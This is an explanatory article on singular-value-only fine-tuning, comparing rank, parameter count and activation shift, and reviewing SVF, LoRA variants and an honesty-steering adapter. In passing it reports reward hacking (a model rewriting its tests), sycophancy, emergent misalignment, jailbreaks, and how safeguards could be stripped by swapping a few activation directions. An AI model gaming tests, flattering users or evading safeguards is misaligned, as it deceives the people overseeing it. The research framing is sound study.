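# Singular-value-only fine-tuning and how low-dimensional alignment behaviors are

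## Fine-tuning, weight matrices and three meanings of "low-dimensional"

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant, and other people use it later to change how the assistant behaves. In its simplest form, it adjusts every number in the model, often billions of them. Adjusting far fewer numbers sometimes works nearly as well. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7.6-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics word problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers. Singular value fine-tuning also trains relatively few numbers, changing only how strongly a model uses directions it already has.

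Researchers also describe safety behaviors, such as refusing dangerous requests, as "low-dimensional" or "low-rank". These words can refer to the number of trained parameters, the rank of the change in the weights, or the dimensionality of the change in what the model computes. Any of these can be small while another is large.

### Weights, activations and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts consist mainly of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables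 of numbers. A weight matrix W multiplies an input vector a to produce the output vector Wa, and each number in Wa is a weighted sum of the numbers in a.

The weights stay fixed while the model runs, but the vectors, called activations, differ with every prompt. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add their results. A person can intervene on this stream without changing any weights by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, as the model writes. In *The Assistant Axis*, for example, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) added one at a middle layer, at every token.

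Fine-tuning adds an update ΔW to a weight matrix W, giving W + ΔW. For a given input a, the matrix's output then changes by exactly ΔW·a (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025, *Watch the Weights*). Deeper in the network, the input a also changes because earlier layers have updates too.

Two kinds of training produce most updates. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives example answers, and training makes each next token of the example more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The formulas are close relatives. The supervised loss for a prompt x and an example answer y is

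−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where π is the probability the model gives to token yₜ after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Simple reinforcement learning uses the same log-probabilities, but y comes from the model and a reward R(y) multiplies its contribution. An answer with zero reward contributes nothing. Developers usually combine the two. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a sequence of supervised fine-tuning for format and instruction-following, then tuning on human preferences, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

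### Singular values, rank and LoRA

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into simple pieces. It writes W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and Σ holds the singular values, the strengths that link each input direction to its output direction. The same thing as a sum is

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as long, and leaves the input (1, −1) as it was. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1. (Input and output directions coincide here. In general they differ.)

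The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is 2 in this case. The matrix whose rows are both (1, 1) has rank 1, since it sends (1, −1) to zero and produces only multiples of (1, 1).

Rank counts a very weak direction the same as a strong one. Stable rank gives weaker directions less weight by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of 103/100, or 1.03. If the four singular values are equal and nonzero, both measures are 4.

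How low-rank a real update looks depends on the measure. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 10,000 instruction examples and compared the update with random noise of the same shape. Each entry below is a share of the maximum possible rank, averaged over the model's matrices. "Energy" means the sum of squared singular values.

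| Measure | Fine-tuning update | Random noise | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 54.1% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The update is almost indistinguishable from noise by the measure in the first row, but 4.5 times more concentrated by the measure in the last. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions on top of a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction holds only 4.2% of the energy on average, so "concentrated" here does not mean that the update lies along one direction.

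Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, forces the update to have low rank from the start. The original method (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*) keeps the matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. If B is the column (1, 2, 3) and A is the row (4, 5, 6), then BA is a 3-by-3 matrix with rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). The six numbers in B and A determine all nine entries of BA, which has rank 1 because every row is a multiple of (4, 5, 6).

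LoRA saves more on larger matrices. At rank r, it trains (m + n)r numbers for an m-by-n matrix instead of mn. With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, the example values in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), it trains 65,536 numbers for a square matrix instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. They hypothesized that the change a task requires has a low "intrinsic rank", and much of the later discussion of low-dimensional behavior comes from this hypothesis.

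### The behaviors at issue

Refusal is the simplest of them to state: the model declines a request, normally because it is harmful.

Sycophancy is harder to define. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, define sycophantic agreement as a model's tendency to affirm a user's stated beliefs or preferences too much, often making its answers less accurate. Other studies count different behaviors, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) lists several: giving up a correct answer under pressure, praising work more when the user claims to have written it, and accepting the user's framing of a social conflict. It may be a mistake to look for a single dimensionality of sycophancy, because Chen and colleagues found that one set of attention heads (the separate units within an attention part) carries an opinion the user has stated, while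 a different set responds to bare pushback such as "Are you sure?".

Reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in training to score well without doing the intended task. In the coding experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the model rewrites the tests meant to check its program.

A model is honest when what it states matches what it internally represents as true, so an honest model can still be wrong. This makes honesty hard to measure. TruthfulQA, a common benchmark, comes closer to measuring accuracy, because it scores how often a model repeats false claims that people make.

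A persona is the character a model plays. Commercial chatbots play a helpful assistant by default, but the same model can play a pirate or a ghost. Lu and colleagues prompted three open models to act out 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and found that between 4 and 19 directions captured 70% of the variation among the roles. These directions describe how characters differ from each other. In ordinary chat responses, the whole persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.

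Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusal. Models fine-tuned on the insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, and models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misalignment.

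### Trained parameters, rank and activation shift

The number of trained parameters does not limit how much of the model each one changes. Suppose training adjusts a single number c and multiplies a whole weight matrix W by 1 + c. The update, cW, has one trained parameter, but it has the same rank as W, which is normally the maximum, and it shifts the matrix's outputs in as many directions as those outputs occupy.

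*RandLoRA* (Albert, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produces a full-rank update with relatively few trained parameters by adding up fixed random matrices and training only their scaling factors. For a square weight matrix of width 4,096 and random matrices of rank 32, the paper's formula gives about 528,000 trained parameters. Ordinary LoRA uses about as many for an update of rank 64. At equal parameter counts, RandLoRA closed much of LoRA's remaining gap to full fine-tuning, especially on models that combine images and text, so rank can matter even when the parameter count does not change.

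The opposite case, a low-rank update with many parameters, is more familiar. A rank-one LoRA on Llama-3-8B changes each matrix along a single direction, the minimum for any update, but Morris and colleagues report that it trains about three million parameters. Each matrix needs its own input and output directions, which are each thousands of numbers long.

Training may also change only some of the parameters it is free to change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning that could change every weight. Only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, yet the updates they measured reached over 99% of full rank. Supervised fine-tuning changed most weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the count with a test designed for bf16, the low-precision number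 format in which developers usually store weights, and found the same contrast, with 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

Some of the sparsity and near-full rank may come from rounding, so neither is safe to take at face value. A change smaller than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values is lost to rounding, and in Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights in bf16, 77% to 98% of them never changed. In the released reinforcement-learning stage of another open model, OLMo 2 1B, only 3% of the update's directions were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce.

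Activation shift is the difference between the fine-tuned and the original model's activations on the same prompts. Its dimension is the number of directions needed to describe that difference. This dimension can be far below the rank of the update. For example, if ΔW multiplies every input by 0.1, it has full rank. But if every test prompt produces an activation along one line, the shift also lies along that line and has dimension one.

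Real models show a milder version. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026), Nakamura compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests. Between 12 and 17 directions, out of 3,584 or 4,096, held 95% of the activation shift. Using a simple count on a different set of thirteen released models, Altaf found that their updates had 91% to 99% of full rank.

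Nakamura's figure is less dramatic than it looks. Its maximum possible value was 200, not 4,096, because 200 prompts can span at most 200 directions. Much of the concentration also comes from an average shift that all the prompts share, and subtracting it raises the count to between 76 and 80. Differences in formatting also inflated the count, by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9 when a tuned model on chat-formatted text was compared with an original model on raw text. Ordinary contrasts, such as English against French, had only about two to three times as many dimensions as the safety shift, so we should expect low-dimensional shifts from many concepts, not just from safety training.

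A low-rank update can also produce a higher-dimensional shift, because the layers after it are not linear. Suppose a rank-one update adds (0.5, 0.5) to two activations, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the next step sets negative numbers to zero. Without the update, the results are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With it, they are (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). The update moved both activations in the same direction, but the results differ by (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which are two separate directions. A transformer has dozens of layers in which this can happen.

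The dimension therefore depends on where it is measured. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones at each layer. After supervised fine-tuning, the change described by the map had an effective rank of one through the first ten layers. The rank peaked around the twentieth layer and returned to one at the end. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the rank kept rising to the last layer.

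### Why the size of a change matters for safety

A behavior that rests on a small change might be easy to find, monitor or undo, but these possibilities depend on different quantities. Finding the change in the weights is easiest when ΔW is concentrated, because anyone with both versions of the model can compute ΔW and inspect its strongest directions. Zhong and Raghunathan do this, then monitor the running model by checking whether its activations align unusually strongly with those directions.

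Undoing a change while the model runs depends on the activation shift. Nakamura points out that if a few directions hold nearly all of this shift, someone with access to both models' activations can replace only those components with the original model's. This works equally well for removing a harmful behavior or a safeguard, so small changes also matter for tamper resistance, which is a safeguard's ability to survive later changes to the weights.

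The number of trained parameters is the least informative of the three measures about how a matrix changes, since one number can rescale the entire matrix. It does limit how much information is needed to pass the change on to someone who has the original model and the training method's fixed parts. For the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained, that is 26 bytes.

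## What changing only the singular values can and cannot do

Singular value fine-tuning (SVF) gives each singular value of a weight matrix its own multiplier and trains only the multipliers. Earlier versions adapted image models, and *Transformer-Squared* (Sun, Cetin and Tang, 2025) applied the method to language models. SVF trains few parameters, but its weight updates are usually not low-rank.

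### The update and its size

SVF keeps U and V frozen and replaces W = UΣVᵀ with

W′ = U(Σ·diag(z))Vᵀ,

where z is the list of multipliers and diag(z) is a matrix with z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If every multiplier is 1, W′ equals W. Subtracting W from W′ gives the update:

ΔW = U diag(σ⊙(z − 1))Vᵀ = σ₁(z₁ − 1)u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂(z₂ − 1)u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here σ is the list of singular values, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Every term with a nonzero singular value and a multiplier other than 1 adds one to the update's rank. If training moves every multiplier away from 1, even slightly, the update has the same rank as W.

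For an m-by-n matrix, SVF trains min(m, n) numbers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with three MLP matrices each, and the smaller dimension of every matrix is 4,096, so SVF trains 3 × 4,096 × 32 = 393,216 numbers. This matches the 0.39 million that Sun, Cetin and Tang report. A rank-one LoRA on the same matrices would train 1.77 million numbers. SVF trains less than a quarter as many, and its updates can have rank up to 4,096.

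SVF can change a matrix at full rank, but it covers only 4,096 of the 16.8 million independent ways a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can change. Sun, Cetin and Tang argue that changing a matrix in a full-rank manner "technically provides more information than low-rank approaches", but neither SVF nor a rank-one LoRA can reproduce most of the updates the other can make.

### Links that SVF cannot create

The original matrix maps the input direction v₁ to σ₁u₁. After SVF, it maps v₁ to z₁σ₁u₁. The link between v₁ and u₁ can become stronger or weaker, vanish (if z₁ is zero) or change sign, but no setting of z makes v₁ produce any u₂. *SVFT* (Lingam, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that changing only the singular values leaves the singular vectors unchanged, except for possible sign flips.

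Most inputs are mixtures of several input directions, and for these SVF can change the direction of the output. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) sends (1, 1) to (3, 1). Scaling its singular values by z = (1/3, 1) makes it send (1, 1) to (1, 1) instead. This changes the proportions of the mixture, but each input direction still maps to the same output direction as before.

Now suppose that an unwanted behavior depends on what this matrix writes along the output direction d = (1, 1)/√2, and that someone wants to remove this direction and keep everything else. Subtracting from each output its component along d gives the target

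(I − ddᵀ)W = [[1.5, −0.5], [−1.5, 0.5]],

where I is the identity matrix and each inner bracket is a row. Every output of the target is a multiple of (1, −1), so nothing remains along d. The wanted change, the target minus W, has two identical rows, (−1.5, −0.5). Its rank is one, and its squared size (the sum of its squared entries) is 5.

The singular directions of W are the coordinate axes, so SVF can change only the two diagonal entries. It gets closest to the target by matching 1.5 and 0.5 on the diagonal and leaving zeros elsewhere. This is z = (0.5, 0.5), which halves the entire matrix. The outputs along d and (1, −1) both fall by half, so SVF has removed no direction. The wanted change has a squared size of 5, and SVF captures 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 of it, or half.

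SVF captures less of the wanted change when d is spread over more of the matrix's output directions. If d is spread evenly over k of them, the best SVF can do is multiply the k corresponding singular values by 1 − 1/k, which captures 1/k of the change. With k = 100, it reduces a hundred singular values by 1% each and captures 1% of the change. If d is itself one of the matrix's output directions, SVF removes it completely by setting one multiplier to zero.

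These limits apply to a single matrix, so a network may still be able to produce the same behavior another way. For example, if a matrix in a later layer has d as one of its input directions, SVF can set the multiplier for d to zero, and the component of the input along d will then have no effect on that matrix's output.

### Tighter and looser restrictions

Several other methods also work with the singular directions of the original weights. We can compare them by writing each update ΔW in those directions, as M = UᵀΔWV. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the amount of uᵢ that the update adds to the output when the input is vⱼ. Diagonal entries change the strength of existing links between input and output directions, and off-diagonal entries create new links.

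Lingam and colleagues point out that if all of M is trainable, the method can reach any matrix P by setting M = Uᵀ(P − W)V. Freezing U and V therefore does not by itself limit which matrices the method can reach. The limited expressiveness of SVFit and SVFT comes from how few entries of M they train, although *CERSA* (2026) attributes it to freezing U and V.

SVFit (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is stricter than SVF because it trains only the r largest singular values and freezes the rest. With r = 1 in the example above, it could change only the singular value 3 and would capture 45% of the wanted change.

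They justify the choice by stating that the top 10%, or even 1%, of singular values make up over 99% of the total. This does not hold for larger language models. Sun, Cetin and Tang found that in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the top 256 singular values made up less than half of the total on average, and less than 20% in the MLP layers.

A direction with a small share of the total may still be important, though, and the evidence is mixed. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) could remove up to 90% of the directions, starting from the weakest, with negligible effect on performance. But when Lingam and colleagues kept only the strongest 1,536 of Gemma-2B's 2,048 directions and then fine-tuned the singular values, the model scored 16.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 40.3% when they kept all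 the directions.

SVFT, the method of Lingam and colleagues, is less restrictive than SVF. It trains the diagonal of M and some off-diagonal entries chosen in advance, such as a band next to the diagonal or a random set. The choice can matter a lot. In the two-by-two example, adding the entry that links the first input to the second output raises the captured share from 50% to 95%, while adding the other off-diagonal entry raises it only to 55%.

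On Gemma-2B, training randomly chosen off-diagonal entries as well as the diagonal raised the GSM8K score from 40.3% to 50.0%. Rank cannot explain the gain, since the diagonal version can already produce full-rank updates. The number of trained parameters also rose about 33-fold, which may explain some of the gain but probably not all of it, because a LoRA with four times as many parameters as the off-diagonal version scored only 43.1%.

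*LoRA-XS* (Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues, 2024) instead trains an r-by-r matrix R that can connect any of the top r input singular directions to any of the top r output singular directions. The update is UᵣΣᵣRVᵣᵀ, where Uᵣ, Σᵣ and Vᵣ hold the top r singular directions and values. The number of trained parameters, r², does not depend on the model's width. Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter method restricts R still further.

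LoRA-XS with r = 64 trains 4,096 parameters per matrix, the same number as SVF on a square matrix of width 4,096. SVF uses all of them to adjust existing links between input and output singular directions. LoRA-XS uses 64 to adjust existing links and 4,032 to add new ones, and it cannot change anything outside the top 64 directions. The only updates both methods can make are changes to the top 64 singular values.

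Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning method resembles LoRA-XS more than SVF. They describe it as reweighting the directions a model already has, but they train a 300-by-300 block of M, and only 300 of its 90,000 entries change singular values. Applied to the last two blocks of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, the method averaged 86.7 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 88.3 for full fine-tuning. This result supports the idea that existing directions are a good basis for new links between them, but it doesn't show that changing only their strengths is enough.

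Another option is to rotate the singular vectors and leave the singular values alone. One of the two methods in *Spectral Adapter* (Zhang and Pilanci, 2024) trains rotations that mix the top r columns of U among themselves, and does the same for V. The update stays inside the r-by-r block that LoRA-XS can change, so LoRA-XS with the same r can make any update that these rotations can.

Rotations also fail in the two-by-two example, for the opposite reason to SVF: they cannot change the singular values. They can turn the stronger output direction to (1, −1), as the target requires, but the singular values stay at 3 and 1, so the matrix still produces output along d with strength 1. The squared distance to the target falls from 5 to about 1.6. It falls to zero if the singular values are also changed to √5 and 0.

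The table compares the methods on one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

| Method | What training can change | Trained numbers | Highest rank of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVFit, r = 64 | The 64 largest singular values | 64 | 64 |
| SVF | All singular values | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| SVFT, one band on each side | All singular values and links between neighboring directions | 12,286 | 4,096 |
| Spectral Adapter (rotation), r = 64 | The orientation of the top 64 directions | 4,032 | 64 |
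| LoRA-XS, r = 64 | All links among the top 64 directions | 4,096 | 64 |
| LoRA, rank one | One input and one output direction, both free | 8,192 | 1 |

### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

If ordinary fine-tuning mostly adjusted singular values, SVF would be a close substitute for it. Most of the evidence points the other way.

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) compares a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained further, one for following instructions and one for long reasoning. The main singular values had all changed by nearly the same factor, which SVF could do by setting every multiplier to the same number. The singular vectors had also rotated, with nearly the same rotation on the input and output sides. He and Cao conclude that this rotation accounts for most of what the model learned.

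Full fine-tuning can change singular values very little. *CORA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a relative change of about 0.001 after full fine-tuning of LLaMA-2-7B on commonsense questions. It also found that the input and output directions moved together almost perfectly, but its measure is close to its maximum even if neither side moves, so this result is little evidence of how much they rotated.

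*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tested the effect of restoring a model's original singular values after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, while keeping the new singular vectors. Performance hardly changed, either on the kind of task the model had trained on or on others.

Findings differ on which singular vectors rotate during fine-tuning. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that the top ones do, while Yu and colleagues found that the top ones stay nearly fixed and those with smaller singular values move more. Both may be right, because Yu and colleagues also found that how much a direction rotates depends mainly on the size of the update relative to the original weights.

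A very small update can also rotate singular vectors a lot if their singular values are close together. Adding 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(3, 1) turns its singular vectors by about 0.14 degrees, but the same addition to diag(1.01, 1) turns them by 22.5 degrees. Singular values usually lie closer together below the strongest few, so we should expect the weaker directions to rotate more even if training does nothing special to them.

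Changing singular values can be effective, even though ordinary training, which is free to change everything, barely relies on it. SVF improves scores on several tasks, and other restricted methods can also benefit from changing singular values. CORA, for instance, rotates the singular vectors of small slices of each matrix. When Wang and colleagues also let it rescale the singular values of those slices, its average score on commonsense questions rose from 68.0% to 81.8% in the smallest version, but by only 0.8 to 2.4 points in the larger ones. The honesty-steering method *AntiPaSTO* (2026) also combines rotation with changes to singular values.

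### What success or failure would show

If a model can learn to refuse harmful requests when only its singular values are trained, the links already present in its weights are sufficient for refusal when they have the right strengths. This would not show that ordinary safety training works the same way, and the evidence on rotation suggests that it may not. It also would not show that refusal is confined to a small part of the model, because SVF may have changed hundreds of thousands of multipliers across every layer. Success with SVFit on a handful of singular values in one layer would be better evidence that refusal is confined in this way, although a different handful might have worked equally well.

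Success also does not show that the model's own singular directions are special. Testing that requires repeating the training with other frozen directions, as Bałazy and colleagues did for LoRA-XS at rank 4. On QNLI, a question-answering task, accuracy was 90.9% with the singular directions of the original weights and 88.8% with random ones. On SST-2, a task of classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 94.7% with either set.

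Failure is harder to interpret, because the necessary links may be missing or training may have missed a good setting that exists. Sun, Cetin and Tang give a clear example of training missing a better setting. When they trained SVF to predict the text of worked solutions, Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 60.5%, even though setting every multiplier to 1 would have kept it at 75.9%.

Comparing methods helps explain their failures. As long as no singular value is exactly zero, which a multiplier could not change, SVF can reach everything that SVFit can, and SVFT can reach everything that SVF can. If SVFT installs a behavior and SVF does not, new links are a likely reason. The researcher would still have to rule out that SVFT succeeded only because it trained more numbers, for example by giving SVF additional matrices to adjust.

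LoRA-XS at r = 64 avoids this problem on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, where it trains as many parameters as SVF. If LoRA-XS succeeds and SVF fails, the behavior probably needs new links among strong directions. The opposite result would suggest that it needs adjustments to many weaker directions. If both fail but an ordinary low-rank LoRA succeeds, the behavior probably needs new links involving directions outside the top 64.

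## Experiments that train singular values: task skills and honesty

The published SVF experiments on language models train skills such as math and coding. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains only singular values to install or remove refusal, sycophancy, reward hacking or a harmful persona. The closest test on an alignment trait is *AntiPaSTO*, in which the independent researcher Michael Clark steers models toward or away from honesty by both changing singular values and rotating singular vectors. When Clark tested each change separately, changing only the singular values had almost no effect.

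### Math, coding and science questions

Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI tested SVF on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mistral-7B. They trained a separate set of multipliers for each of three tasks: grade-school math problems (GSM8K), short programming problems (MBPP-Pro) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Easy).

They used REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, to maximize

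J(z) = E[r(ŷ, y) · log π_z(ŷ | x)] − λ · D_KL(π_z ‖ π₀).

Here ŷ is the model's answer to a question x. The reward r is 1 if ŷ agrees with the correct answer y and −1 if it doesn't, so training also makes wrong answers less probable. The last term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, which measures how far the probabilities of the tuned model, π_z, have moved from those of the original model, π₀. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's strength. Sun and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 0.3 and kept whichever did best on held-out questions.

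| Model | Training | GSM8K | MBPP-Pro | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 75.89 | 64.65 | 88.59 |
| | LoRA | 77.18 | 67.68 | 88.97 |
| | SVF | 79.15 | 66.67 | 89.56 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 42.83 | 49.50 | 81.65 |
| | LoRA | 44.66 | 51.52 | 81.19 |
| | SVF | 49.74 | 51.52 | 85.14 |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 85.29 | 80.81 | 89.10 |
| | LoRA | 77.26 | 68.69 | 88.55 |
| | SVF | 88.32 | 80.81 | 88.47 |

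SVF raised seven of the nine scores by 1.0 to 6.9 points, left one unchanged, and lowered one by 0.6 points. The coding gains are weak evidence because the MBPP-Pro scores seem to be fractions of 99, which would mean each two-point gain is two more problems solved.

SVF beat LoRA in six of the nine comparisons, but the two methods were also trained differently. The LoRA runs learned to predict the text of worked solutions, while the SVF runs learned from rewards. Sun and colleagues separated the effects of method and training type in further runs on Llama-3-8B. These runs all trained on GSM8K, and the last column gives the score on MATH, a set of competition problems not used in training.

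| Method | Training signal | Matrices | Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 75.89 | 24.54 |
| SVF | Rewards | MLP | 0.39M | 78.62 | 24.20 |
| SVF | Rewards | Attention | 0.16M | 76.19 | 24.20 |
| SVF | Rewards | Both | 0.58M | 79.23 | 25.04 |
| SVF | Worked solutions | Attention | 0.16M | 60.50 | 18.52 |
| LoRA | Rewards | Attention | 6.82M | 57.92 | 15.72 |
| LoRA | Worked solutions | Attention | 6.82M | 77.18 | 24.12 |
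| LoRA | Worked solutions | Both | 35.13M | 75.66 | 22.12 |

Most of SVF's gain comes from the MLP matrices. Scaling only the attention matrices raised the GSM8K score by 0.3 points, or four of the 1,319 test problems. Scaling both the attention and MLP matrices raised it by 3.3 points, or 44 problems.

In the attention-only runs, SVF roughly keeps the original score when trained with rewards but loses 15 points when trained on worked solutions. LoRA gains a little from worked solutions but loses 18 points with rewards. Neither loss is good evidence of a general limit, so these runs don't establish that SVF suits reinforcement learning and LoRA suits supervised training.

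At every learning rate (the size of each training step) that Sun and colleagues tried, LoRA's score collapsed at the start of reinforcement learning and never recovered. The rates they list for these runs range from 0.0002 to 0.05, mostly higher than the 0.000002 to 0.0005 they list for LoRA in general. Steps that are too large can cause this kind of early collapse.

Although SVF failed when trained on worked solutions, supervised training of singular values can compete with other methods. Lingam and colleagues trained only the singular values of Llama-3-8B to predict the text of 40,000 worked math solutions, and the model scored 69.2% on GSM8K. A rank-one LoRA with almost four times as many trained parameters scored 68.8%, and full fine-tuning scored 64.1%. A version that also trained links between different singular directions did much better, at 75.9%, but it trained 27 times as many parameters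 as the singular-value-only version.

The starting points may explain part of the difference. Lingam and colleagues started from a pretrained model, while Sun and colleagues started from a chat model that already solved 76% of the problems in its own style. The official GSM8K solutions are terse and contain calculator notation, so the chat model had to imitate a new style to predict them. With LoRA, the model learned from the same solutions without harm, possibly because LoRA can create links for the new style, whereas SVF has to distort existing ones. Nobody has tested this explanation.

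SVF's gains may not depend on singular directions. Sun and colleagues also tried IA³, an earlier method that trains multipliers for individual entries of the activations and doesn't use SVD. Llama-3-8B solved only 15 fewer GSM8K problems with IA³ than with SVF, and scored slightly higher on coding. The two methods may have used different training signals, but the similar scores suggest that much of the benefit could come from rescaling in almost any set of directions.

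SVF improves scores by changing only singular values, which ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changes. *GRRR* (2026) reports four math runs in which no singular value moved by more than 0.04% of the largest one in its matrix, and a fifth run in which the largest change was 1.29%. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) likewise found no systematic change in the singular values of attention matrices.

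### Reusing the multipliers

*Transformer-Squared* is named for running the model twice on each prompt. The first run identifies the kind of task, and the second answers with multipliers chosen for it. In the most successful version, Sun and colleagues mixed the three trained sets of multipliers into c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ and searched for the coefficients that worked best on ten example problems from a new task. This raised Llama-3-8B's score on MATH from 24.5% to 25.5%, on the coding test HumanEval from 61.0% to 63.0%, and on the harder science questions of ARC-Challenge from 80.6% to 82.6%. Sun and colleagues had no validation set and reported the best of several configurations, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated.

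The coefficients make it hard to interpret each set of multipliers as a separate skill. For the MATH problems, the search gave the smallest of the three coefficients to the multipliers trained on grade-school math, in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Sun and colleagues suggest that competition problems depend more on logical reasoning, which training on science questions may improve more than training on grade-school math does.

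They also applied the multipliers trained on Llama-3-8B directly to Mistral-7B. The two models have matrices of matching sizes, and SVD lists singular values from largest to smallest, so the multiplier for Llama's tenth-strongest direction can scale Mistral's tenth-strongest. As a control, they shuffled each list of multipliers before applying it.

The order of the multipliers clearly mattered, since the ordered multipliers beat the shuffled ones on all six tests, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. But they did little to improve the original Mistral model. They raised its score on three tests, by three questions each (out of 164, 1,172 and 2,376), and lowered it on the other three.

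This doesn't show that the tenth-strongest direction has the same function in both models. If training on Llama barely changed the strongest directions but changed many weak ones, shuffling would apply some of the larger changes to Mistral's strongest directions, which could damage the model whatever those directions do. A better control would shuffle the multipliers only among directions of similar strength.

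### Steering honesty with scaling and rotation

*AntiPaSTO* applies a related change to the matrices that write into the residual stream. In each matrix, Clark selects 128 singular directions and freezes the rest of the matrix, W_res. The new matrix is

W′(α) = U(S + αΔS)R(α)Vᵀ + W_res,

where U, S and V hold the selected directions and singular values. ΔS is a trained change to the singular values, equivalent to SVF on the selected directions. R(α) is a trained rotation that mixes the selected input directions with one another, so it can create links that scaling cannot. The output directions stay fixed.

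The number α works as a dial. At 0 the matrix is unchanged, and at +1 and −1 the adapter applies opposite changes. The rotation has the form

R(α) = (I − αA/2)(I + αA/2)⁻¹,

where A is a trained matrix with Aᵀ = −A. This form guarantees that R(−α) exactly undoes R(α).

The training data consists of 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", followed by the same question or statement. Clark stops the model before it answers and compares the activations at the last token, which are about 95% identical. The remaining difference is a vector, d. Training looks for an adapter that changes this difference in opposite directions along d when the dial is at +1 and −1. If δ₊ and δ₋ are the two changes, the core of the objective is to make

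cos(δ₊, d) · cos(δ₋, d)

negative, where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

Two constraints keep the model usable. One limits how far the adapter may shift next-token probabilities, which prevents gibberish. The other requires the model's preference between the two kinds of prompt to move in opposite directions at the two ends of the dial. No human labels any answers, but Clark needs a small validation set after training to find out which end of the dial is honest.

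Clark evaluated the adapter on 1,360 moral dilemmas from an existing benchmark, DailyDilemmas. Each describes a situation and asks whether to take a particular action, such as telling a white lie to explain being late for work. The dilemmas are very different from the training prompts, so the adapter must generalize to do well on them. However, they only test the model's advice, and a model could recommend honesty in every dilemma and still make statements that it internally represents as false.

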